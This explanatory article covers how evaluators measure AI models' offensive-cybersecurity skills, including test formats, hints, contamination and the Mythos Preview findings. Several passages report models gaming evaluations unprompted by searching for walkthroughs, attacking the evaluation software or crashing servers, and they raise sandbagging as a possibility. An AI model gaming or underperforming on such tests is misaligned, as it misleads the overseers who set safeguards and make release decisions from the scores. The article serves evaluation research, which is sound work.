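# Measuring the Offensive Cybersecurity Skills of AI Models: Test Design, Elicitation and Controls

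## What do offensive-security tests of AI models measure, and what can distort them?

Offensive-security tests measure how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. An evaluator gives the model a target and ordinary hacking tools, lets it work alone, and records whether it reached a stated goal. AI developers test their own models this way before release. Government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run these tests, as do security firms such as Irregular, which builds tests for several large developers. The results influence which safeguards developers add to a model and whether they release it to the public.

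A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or series of actions that uses the flaw to gain access. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have an entry in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and security people call each one listed there a CVE. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

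A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold (also called a "harness"), which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output and keeps some memory of what has happened. A model running in a scaffold is an agent. Evaluators measure the agent's work in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A grader, usually a small program, decides whether the agent passed. The transcript is the full record of the agent's actions, their results and any visible reasoning.

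Offensive-security tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user asks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user. Evaluators measuring capability therefore often switch off the filters and monitoring that surround the public version. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it does this to measure the underlying model. The Claude models in those runs kept their safety training, so they could still have declined a task. Even so, a score from a run without the filters and monitoring is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released product.

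### The test formats, from quiz to live target

The easiest format to run is the knowledge question, often multiple choice. *CyberCertBench* (2026), which tests models on the content of professional security certificates, describes multiple-choice benchmarks as easy to measure and scale, and contrasts them with agent tests, which also involve tool use and planning. Knowledge questions don't test whether a model can apply what it knows. A model may describe a class of flaw accurately and still fail to find an example of it in ten thousand lines of code.

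Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and participants solve the task by recovering it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions and rates their difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve them, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. AISI writes its own tasks and sorts them by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks, ranging from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which means ten or more years in the field. Only 8 of the 70 are at the expert level.

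A CTF usually tests one skill at a time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that the format represents defensive monitoring poorly. A CTF also reveals that a flaw exists and that somebody has already exploited it, which a real attacker would have to work to find out.

In a third format, the agent must reproduce or exploit a documented vulnerability in real software instead of solving an invented puzzle. This addresses the complaint that puzzles are artificial. But *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that these tests still present vulnerabilities one at a time and ready-packaged, so the agent doesn't have to discover them or chain several together across live systems.

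Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can chain many steps into one attack. The best-documented is AISI's "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Counting the steps completed as well as the full solves gives evaluators a finer measure than pass or fail. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

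The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. It has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. Results from long chains can also be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which AISI built around industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the range's ordinary office-type systems, so the failure gave almost no information about its skill at attacking such equipment.

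The most realistic tests use real systems. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that the evaluators can verify, with no planted flaw or planned solution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. Failure is harder to interpret in such tests because the model may have lacked the skill, or the target may have had no flaw that anyone could feasibly find and exploit. Difficulty ratings are also predictions, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%). Even these tests are sometimes simplified. For one browser challenge, Irregular had turned off a protective layer that ordinary users have, so the exploit alone would not have fully compromised a normal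 browser.

The models taking these tests are no longer weak. AISI reports that in spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* records that scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, according to SecurityWeek. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with safeguards disabled, both models beat the institute's hardest range in every completed run. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, found that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anybody can download and run it, and a company cannot withdraw it.

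### One attempt, from prompt to graded flag

Suppose an evaluator sets up a small web server for an invented firm and hides a flag on it that only an administrator can read. This tests a model's skill at finding and exploiting a weakness in an unfamiliar web application.

The attempt starts with a prompt that gives the server's address and the goal, and perhaps some of the application's source code. Every further detail makes the task easier, so the score can reflect the help given as well as the model's skill. If the prompt names the faulty file, the test no longer covers finding the weakness. Zhang and colleagues report results with and without guidance separately. In their guided mode, the agent answers a series of smaller questions on the way to the flag, starting, for instance, with which file holds the account credentials.

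A model's training can also distort its score. If the evaluator took the puzzle from a public competition, solutions may be online, and a model that read them in training could pass by recall. The model may also refuse the task, since developers train models to turn down requests that look harmful. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score drops for a reason unrelated to skill. A model could in principle also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, which would look like any other failure in the score.

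The agent then works in a loop that Zhang and colleagues write as three operations. At step *t*, the model reads its memory *m*ₜ and produces a response *r*ₜ that contains an action *a*ₜ. The framework executes *a*ₜ on the environment *s*ₜ₋₁, which changes to *s*ₜ and yields an observation *o*ₜ. The scaffold adds the response and the observation to memory, giving *m*ₜ₊₁ for the next step.

Test results depend heavily on the details of that loop. The Cybench agent's memory held only the initial prompt and the last three rounds, so a clue found in round 2 was gone by round 6 unless the model had copied it into its running notes. A model that fails for this reason might succeed in a scaffold with a better memory. Changing the scaffold can also help one model and hurt another. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their standard scaffold with one that had a fuller terminal, or with one that had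 web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse. An evaluator who had tried only one scaffold would have misjudged the size of the gap between those two models, and possibly which one was better.

The invented firm's server can be faulty. If it never started properly, the model cannot get the flag, however skilled it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one cyber task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. To catch such faults, Zhang and colleagues write a solution script for every task, run it automatically, and check that each server responds. Setup errors can also make a task easier than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI's test of that model contained an error that gave it a head start. A solution script would not catch that kind of error, because it only shows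 that the intended route works, not whether an easier one exists.

Evaluators cap the steps, tokens or money an agent can use, and an agent that hits the cap fails even if it was close to succeeding. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) counted any attempt that cost more than $3 in model fees as a failure.

The agent may also leave the intended path. It might search the internet for a published walkthrough, or go after the evaluation software in place of the invented firm's server. Many sources call this cheating; "shortcut" is the more neutral word, since it carries no suggestion of intent. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define it by its effect on the measurement: the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. A background page from NIST spells out the consequence, which is that whether the model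 broke a stated rule, or could have known better, is beside the point. If the evaluator meant to test web exploitation and the agent passed by web search, the pass is invalid as a measurement of web exploitation. (For someone studying tendency the same event is a result in its own right. AISI found that every model it checked for the behaviour attempted it at least some of the time, with nobody having prompted it to.)

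Finally, the agent submits a string, and the grader compares it with the right answer and records 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues' grader also awards the point if the flag merely appears in the output of a command. Where an agent has its own copy of the target's files, they put a dummy flag in the copy, so that only the real server yields the right string. This is a sensible precaution, but the grader still checks only whether the agent obtained the flag, not how. Tests without a flag can be even less strict. In CAISI's internal tests on catalogued vulnerabilities, some models passed by crashing the target server with a generic overload attack instead of exploiting the vulnerability in question. Reviewers can detect this only by reading the transcript.

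### The confounds and their direction

A confound is anything other than the skill under test that moves the score. The attempt just described ran into eight of them.

| Confound | Usual effect on the score | What the result may reflect instead of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hints and starting information | Raises it | Finishing an attack after someone else has found the weakness |
| Contamination (exposure to the task or its solution in training) | Raises it | Recall of a published answer |
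| Shortcuts | Raise it | Web search, or a gap in the grader |
| Faulty environment | Usually raises it; lowers it where the fault makes the task unsolvable | An unintended open door, or a dead server |
| Weak scaffold | Lowers it | Missing tools or lost notes |
| Small budget | Lowers it | The cap on tokens, money or steps |
| Refusal | Lowers it | Training to decline harmful requests |
| Sandbagging | Lowers it | Deliberate underperformance |

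Whether an entry in this table is an error depends on what the evaluator claims. A test that names the vulnerable file is a good test of exploitation and misleads only when it is reported as a test of discovery. The same applies to token budgets. For its long-running trend, AISI gives models a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says this artificially lowers success rates. AISI accepts this so that it can compare models over several years, because without the cap recent models succeed too often for the trend measure to work. The resulting figures are valid for comparing models under fixed conditions, but they underestimate the most a model can do.

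There is no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to cancel out, because they differ in size from task to task and affect some models more than others. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a tight cap hides part of the difference between a new model and an old one. Shortcuts also distort rankings. As NIST observes, a loophole in effect penalises models that keep to the intent of the instructions, so a more compliant model can rank below a less skilled one.

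### What a wrong score costs

People who trust an inflated score put effort in the wrong place. If defenders took the server-crashing models' passes at face value, they would hurry to patch vulnerabilities that those models had not shown they could exploit, and would learn nothing about overload attacks. A government might restrict a model that adds little to what attackers can already do, and so keep it from security teams who would have used it to find and fix flaws.

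A score that understates a model's skills can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards, because developers base safeguards and release decisions on test results. OpenAI, for example, requires additional safeguards before it releases a model that it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level defined partly by the ability to build working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. A model can reach such a level but score below it because its scaffold failed to keep track of the task or its budget ran out.

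A deflated score is probably the worse error when a developer publishes a model's weights, because once people have downloaded them, the developer can't tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model as it could with one it hosts. AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models trail the closed ones by 4 to 7 months is in practice an estimate of how long defenders have to prepare. AISI says its setup probably understated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Defenders therefore have somewhat less time than the published figure suggests, unless the same effort would have raised the closed models' scores just as much.

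## How much do hints and starting information change the result?

The information condition of a test is what the evaluator tells the model about the target and its weakness before the attempt, and it can greatly change the score. In one experiment, giving the model a short public description of each vulnerability raised the share of tasks solved from 1 in 15 to 13 in 15, with the same model and tools.

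### One weakness, seven starting points

In this example, the invented firm's web server runs a customer portal with a page for downloading invoices. The program behind that page never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. An evaluator can start a model with the information in any row of this table, and each row adds to the rows above it.

| What the evaluator supplies | In the example | Skill still under test |
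|---|---|---|
| An unnamed target among many | A range of addresses with 40 services, one of them the portal | Surveying the network, choosing where to spend effort, then finding and exploiting a flaw |
| A named target | The portal's address | Finding a flaw and exploiting it |
| A described weakness | A sentence saying that the invoice page does not check ownership | Locating the flaw, working out how to trigger it and exploiting it |
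| The faulty code | The function that fetches an invoice | Working out how an outsider's request reaches that function, and exploiting it |
| A crash report or the fix | The ownership check that the developers later added | Inferring from the correction what an attacker could do before it |
| A partial plan | A list of intermediate goals, such as learning how the portal numbers its invoices | Carrying out each step |
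| A full solution script | A program that worked on a copy of the portal | Running it, and adapting it where the real server differs |

Moving from one row to the next doesn't always remove the same amount of work. For the invoice page, the one-sentence description removes most of it, because the flaw is easy to exploit once you know it is there. A similar description of a memory error in an operating system would leave most of the work still to do.

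An agent given a hint also knows there is a flaw to find, as it would in a CTF. If the hint mentions the invoice page, the agent learns that it can ignore the rest of the site.

The evaluator also chooses what counts as success. In one test, the agent may only need to find an input that crashes the program, while in another it must run its own commands on the machine. Two tests with identical hints can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

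### GPT-4 with and without the description

The 13-in-15 result comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are public but not yet patched by the target's owner, in websites, Python packages and container software. They ran GPT-4 in a 91-line scaffold with a browser, a terminal, web search and a code interpreter. They checked the results by hand and counted a vulnerability as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description of each vulnerability, and 1 (7%) without it. The nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

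Finding the vulnerabilities seems not to have been GPT-4's only difficulty. Fang and colleagues counted how often it identified the right vulnerability without help. It did so for 5 of the 15, but exploited only one of those five. If finding them were the only difficulty, one might expect it to have exploited about four.

The five-attempt rule probably explains most of this. With the description, all five attempts target the right flaw, and single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Without it, the agent may identify the right flaw in only one of the five attempts, and so have only one chance to exploit it. At a 40% success rate, five identified flaws would yield about two exploits, which is not far from the one it achieved. This rough calculation assumes that the five flaws were of average difficulty and that the agent identified each only once. Still, the data are compatible with a gap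 that comes almost entirely from finding the flaws rather than exploiting them.

Some of the agent's trouble finding vulnerabilities came from the scaffold. Without a description, the agent typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without backtracking. It also averaged slightly fewer actions (21.3, against 24.3 with the description), although it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text the model could hold at once was partly responsible, and expect that a planning module and subagents would help. The gap between results with and without the description therefore measures how much this model, in this scaffold, depended on being told where to look.

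Fifteen tasks are enough to show that the description helped, but too few to show by how much. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for 13 successes in 15, and from almost zero to 32% for 1 in 15. The true ratio between the two success rates could be as low as two or far above thirteen. Each task changes the success rate by nearly seven percentage points, and some failures had unusual causes. One of the two tasks that GPT-4 failed with the description had a detailed description in Chinese but a prompt in English. The sample was also limited to open-source software whose flaws the researchers could reproduce. Because only one model solved any tasks, the experiment could not show how the gap changes as models improve.

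### How benchmarks build hints in

Cybench's guided mode gives the model intermediate questions that amount to something close to a partial plan. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that even with this help the best model, GPT-4o, solved only 7 of the 40 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B solved 6 each, and the weakest models solved 2. Models failed most tasks outright, but when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question answered, 58.8% of the model-task pairs scored above zero. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's documentation of the model, Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench task on the first attempt by April 2026, which left no room for guidance to raise its score.

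*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests agents on vulnerabilities in real web applications, in two settings. In the "zero-day" setting the agent gets no information about the flaw. In the "one-day" setting it gets the high-level description from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. (All the flaws are public, so "zero-day" refers only to what the evaluator tells the agent.)

Here the description made almost no difference. *CyberEvolver* (2026) tabulates the best original results on two measures. Agents scored 8.0% without the description and 7.0% with it on the first measure, and 10.0% and 12.5% on the second, where the difference is one vulnerability out of 40. *CyberEvolver* warns that the table isn't a controlled leaderboard and uses a later version of the benchmark for its own tests because an audit had found validity problems in the original.

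Simple arithmetic helps reconcile this with GPT-4's jump from 1 to 13. Suppose a model finds a given flaw with probability *f*, and exploits a flaw it knows about with probability *e*. It then scores about *e* with the description and *f* × *e* without it, so the description adds *e*(1 − *f*). That is 81 percentage points if *e* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, but only 9 if both are 0.1. A description does little for a model that finds everything unaided or one that can't exploit the flaw anyway, which was probably the position of most agents on CVE-Bench in early 2025. The gap is widest for models that can exploit flaws but rarely find them unaided, so evaluators can't use a gap measured on one model to correct another model's score.

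*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects and has four levels of information for the agent. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw, but doesn't have to take control of anything.

| CyberGym level | What the agent has | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code from before the fix | Open-ended search for flaws |
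| 1 (main setting) | Also a text description | A public report with no working demonstration |
| 2 | Also the record of a crash, with function names and line numbers | A complete report |
| 3 | Also the fix and the corrected code | The period after a patch comes out, before everyone has installed it |

An agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1. Its success rate was much higher at levels 2 and 3. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, which GPT-5 achieved at level 1 on a subset of 300 tasks.

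The step from level 0 to level 1 is hard to interpret because CyberGym's descriptions reveal a lot about each vulnerability. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the developers' notes on each fix, and the researchers excluded vulnerabilities whose notes lacked details such as the approximate location and cause. One description names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the crash, which comes close to pointing out the faulty code.

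The level 0 score understates how well agents find flaws. An agent at that level may look for any flaw, but it scores only if its input crashes the old version of the program and not the corrected one. A different flaw that the fix left untouched doesn't count. Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed the corrected versions, and these led them to nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In a separate open-ended search of 431 projects, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days. The 3.5% therefore measures only how often GPT-4.1 found one particular flaw in a program.

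More recent benchmarks test stages before and after the original CyberGym task. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 vulnerabilities to test the whole sequence from discovery to a working patch. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts about where the original task ends. It gives the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, and asks for an exploit that runs code on the target. Testers can withhold each item separately, and the fix is withheld by default. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With safeguards off, a two-hour limit and the targets' standard defences disabled, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

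Those counts include only exploits of the flaw that the researchers had supplied. The agents obtained many more flags than that: 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. In 69 and 90 cases respectively, the agent had got in through some other flaw. Usually it had noticed a more powerful one close by while studying the one it was given. Occasionally it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and went looking elsewhere. (Some of these may have been flaws it remembered from training.)

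A hint therefore doesn't confine a capable agent to the task the evaluator intended. Mythos Preview leads by 37 tasks on the strict count, but by only 16 on the count of flags. The strict count is the better measure of skill at exploiting a given flaw, but the count of flags is more informative for a defender who wants to know whether an attacker with one lead can break into a program.

### Unnamed targets and false leads

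Nearly all these tests name the target. In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) instead placed 40 vulnerable web services on one machine without telling the agents what the services were or what was wrong with them. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 11 correct flags, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 with 7 each.

These scores are low, but it isn't clear how much of the difficulty came from not knowing the target. The published results compare models that all faced the 40 services together, with no matching runs on one service at a time. The scaffold also scanned the machine, listed every open port and sent a team of agents to each one in turn, so each agent started with the address of a single service, which is close to the named-target condition. Four of the six models worked through all 40 services within their budgets.

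Two extra challenges in the same paper are closer to a real search because each has a second service that the agent can't see until it has broken into the first. Together they contain five flags, and no model found more than two.

Ordinary CTFs also help agents by containing almost nothing meant to deceive them. Real systems contain outdated notes and sometimes deliberate decoys. To measure the effect of misleading content, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, wrote 11 web challenges and first ran six models on them without any such content. The agents obtained the flag in 136 of 330 attempts, or 41%. The researchers then reran the more solvable challenges with one misleading item added to the web pages, such as a note pointing to a fake administrator's area. They left the real flaw and the route to the flag unchanged.

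The traps' effect on solve rates varied a lot between models. The two most harmful kinds, which offered the agent a false goal or a tempting place to explore, typically cut GPT-OSS 120B's successes by between half and two-thirds, but Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. Two models with equal scores on tasks without traps can therefore perform quite differently in a messier environment. Even agents that still got the flag typically took 20 extra turns, when a success without traps usually took 10 to 30 in total. Under a tight cap on turns, many of those successes would have been failures.

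The reported effects on solve rates come from only five challenges, and GPT-5 was tested against only the five traps that had been most effective against the other models. The agents were not warned about traps, and a warning might have helped.

Golinelli and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that laid out a methodical workflow and listed common types of flaw, with sample tests for each. It raised solve rates only slightly. General advice like this seems to help much less than a fact about the target, perhaps because the models already learned the advice in training.

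### Did small models "find" Mythos Preview's vulnerabilities?

In April 2026 a public dispute began over the value of a hint. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had mostly saturated Anthropic's internal and external benchmarks, so they had turned to searching for unknown flaws in real software. They reported thousands of serious ones. The few they could describe included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

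The prompt amounted to a request to find a vulnerability in the program. The agents still had some direction, because the model first ranked the source files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and each agent then focused on a different file. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort disputed how exclusive this ability was. He founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Fort tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in FreeBSD, another operating system. He gave them just the faulty function, with notes on what it does and which value an outsider controls. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one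 of the eight recovered the full reasoning, even though the prompt had told the models to consider the numerical wraparound that the flaw depends on.

Fort calls these results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and he does not claim that they could have carried out the whole search. He argues that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search by itself, so the system around the model matters more than the model.

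After a reader objected that one of the small models still reported a flaw when he showed it the repaired function, Fort ran both versions through most of the same models, generally three times each. Testing the faulty version alone would have shown no difference between the models, because all of them reported the flaw every time. But GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 also reported a flaw in the repaired version every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions in all its runs. A model that calls both versions vulnerable has not shown that it can tell them apart, so its correct answer on the faulty one is very weak evidence of skill.

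*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the rival company Semgrep, tests the effect of the hint by comparing five models on the whole file and on the isolated function, with eight runs per model on each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described part of the FreeBSD flaw's mechanism in all 16 of their combined runs on the function, but in only 2 of 16 on the whole file. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs. When it saw only the function, it identified all three elements of the flaw in one run and two of the three in the other seven.

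Semgrep concludes that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", which is slightly harsher than its tables support. In one whole-file run, Qwen 3.6-plus named the right OpenBSD function first and gave two of the three elements. Some of the credit on isolated functions, however, was easy to earn. Gemini 3.1 Pro got a partial grade eight times for naming the faulty FreeBSD function without explaining the mechanism, when that was the only function it had seen.

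Another replication, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, shows that a hint can be hard to distinguish from a scaffold. The model under test divided the file containing the FreeBSD flaw into 42 pieces, and each piece got its own agent. The prompt for the flaw tells the agent to focus on a range of 58 lines, but that range came from the model's own division of the file. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models got only partial results on two other showcased flaws, in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

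So software can do some of the narrowing that Fort did by hand. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models in a scaffold that narrowed the search, but didn't claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc Security still started from files it knew contained a flaw, and its results table doesn't count false alarms from the other pieces. Somebody searching a whole operating system would have to sort through those false alarms.

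On this evidence, Fort is right that cheap models can spot simple flaws once something has narrowed the search. That doesn't establish the stronger claim that small models could have done what Mythos Preview did. All the companies involved had something to sell, but the experiments agree fairly well once you account for what each model had at the start.

The dispute was also mostly about finding flaws, but an attacker must be able to exploit them as well, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw but didn't require them to build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues did require this, using flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had already found. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment.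 Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned about this ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Supplying the flaw made models look alike in Fort's FreeBSD test because spotting it was the task. The Firefox test also supplied the flaws, but the models still had to exploit them, which was the harder part and the one on which they differed.

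### When a hinted test is the realistic one

Real attackers also have descriptions and tips, because software makers announce the flaws they fix and researchers publish analyses of them. Arguably, then, a test without hints is artificially hard and makes models look safer than they are.

For known flaws this is correct. Once a patch is out, anybody can read the description and compare the old code with the new. CyberGym notes that attackers do this routinely, and its level 3 is designed to imitate it. For someone running an unpatched server in 2024, GPT-4's 87% was a much better guide to the danger than its 7%. The starting materials in ExploitGym suit a defender who has just received a report of a flaw and needs to know how urgent it is.

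The argument fails for unknown flaws, because nobody can describe a flaw before it has been found. Fort's instruction to consider wraparound came from someone who already knew the answer. It would be fair in a discovery test only if a scaffold had produced it without access to the answer, and had also produced similar suggestions for all the harmless functions.

Even for known flaws, a test's hints are usually better than an attacker's, because the description in a test always matches the target. An attacker who reads a new CVE entry still has to find out which organisations run the affected version and haven't patched it, and may run into decoys. A score achieved with the description therefore estimates the chance of success against a machine already known to be vulnerable, which is higher than the chance of breaking into a particular organisation.

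Tests that supply partial plans or solution scripts represent a different threat, a beginner who follows a published guide or runs someone else's tool. They also help explain why an agent fails. If it fails without help but succeeds with a plan, it can carry out the steps but was missing the idea. If it fails even with a working script, the cause may be clumsy tool use or a broken server, so its unaided failure isn't evidence that it can't find flaws.

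## Has the model seen the target or its solution before?

A model may already know the answer from its training data, even when the evaluator gives no hints. In the main study of this contamination, agents scored about twice as high on old public puzzles as on new ones. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from memory, and studies that looked for recall more directly have found little.

### How solutions get into the training data

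After a hacking competition, players publish write-ups that explain how they solved the tasks and sometimes include the flags. Researchers then republish the tasks in benchmarks. NYU CTF Bench contains tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and its companion software package gives access to every flag. Catalogued vulnerabilities also have CVE entries, patches and published exploits. Developers train models on huge quantities of public web text, which may include any of this material.

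Some teams deliberately train models on public write-ups. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes CYBER-ZERO, a project that uses a language model to turn write-ups into full records of an agent at work, including the trial and error, and then trains other models on those records. This is a sensible way to teach hacking skills, but it spoils any test that reuses the same tasks.

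Developers can try to filter test material out of the training data. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training models for security work, notes that security benchmarks often draw on the same public material as the training data. Its filters removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples. But a filter that looks for matching names and text could miss a write-up that describes the task in other words. Outsiders can't check the training data of commercial models because the developers don't publish it.

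### Remembering an answer and knowing a technique

Dynastic, a Cybench task, gives the model an encrypted message and the short program that encrypted it. The program shifts each letter along the alphabet by the letter's position in the message. A model might output a flag it memorized in training. It might instead have learned from a write-up of Dynastic that the solution is to shift the letters back, and then write code to do that. Or it might never have been trained on Dynastic, but have learned to reverse this kind of cipher from many other puzzles.

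Recalling a flag from memory is no evidence of skill. A model that remembers the method for a particular task still has to carry it out, so its success shows about as much as if the evaluator had supplied a plan. If the task is to reverse a cipher, knowing how to reverse ciphers of that kind is the skill being tested, even if the model learned it from other people's write-ups, as human experts do.

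It is hard to distinguish remembering a method from knowing a technique. *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, found that models do well on tasks involving well-known mistakes in the use of encryption but struggle with problems that need advanced mathematics. A model trained on many accounts of the same mistake has arguably learned a technique, because it can exploit that mistake wherever somebody repeats it. The practical test is whether the model would also succeed on a target it had never seen.

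As with hints, whether recall is an error depends on what the evaluator claims. If a model can recall an exploit for a flaw from 2021, an attacker can use that exploit against any server that still has the flaw.

### Old tasks against live ones

While a competition is still running, its tasks have no published solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) used this to compare the same agents on old and new tasks. The agents were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each run in two scaffolds built for CTFs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The 180 old tasks came from NYU CTF Bench, and the new ones came from five competitions in July and August 2025. Each agent had three attempts at a task, with a cap of about $3 on each, and the task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

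On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and scaffold had a higher success rate on the old tasks, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. The published percentages imply that there were 176 live tasks and that each combination solved between 9 and 17 of them, so differences between individual combinations could easily be due to chance, but the overall gap between old and live tasks is too large to be.

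The difference could still arise because the live tasks were harder. To check, Lee and colleagues used the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives to each event. These weights combine participation, results and votes from players. They averaged 31.64 for the old events and 39.64 for the live ones. Lee and colleagues call these averages broadly comparable, but the higher live average suggests that the live tasks were somewhat harder, which weakens the case for contamination.

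The average weight of the live events is high because of two of them, UIUCTF (69.35) and SekaiCTF (55). The other three have weights of about 24.5, below the average for the old tasks. SekaiCTF was clearly very hard for these agents, since five of the six combinations earned no rank, which suggests that they solved nothing. But a rough calculation from the published figures shows that leaving SekaiCTF out would raise the agents' live average to less than 8%, so it explains little of the gap.

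Event weights are also a poor guide to difficulty for weak agents. The score of an agent that solves one task in ten depends on how many easy tasks an event has, but a weight describes the event as a whole. Lee and colleagues show that scores on the old benchmark poorly predicted what these agents could do on new tasks, but they say they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

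Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of memory by instructing D-CIPHER in the prompt not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task and to rely only on its own reasoning. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). They take this as a sign that a significant part of the original score came from contamination.

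That evidence is weak. A model can't reliably switch off its memory of one puzzle, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using legitimate general knowledge. Giving the same instruction on the live tasks would have helped, because a similar drop there could not have come from remembered solutions. The difference could also be due to chance. In a simple test that treats the two sets of runs as independent, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the instruction had no effect.

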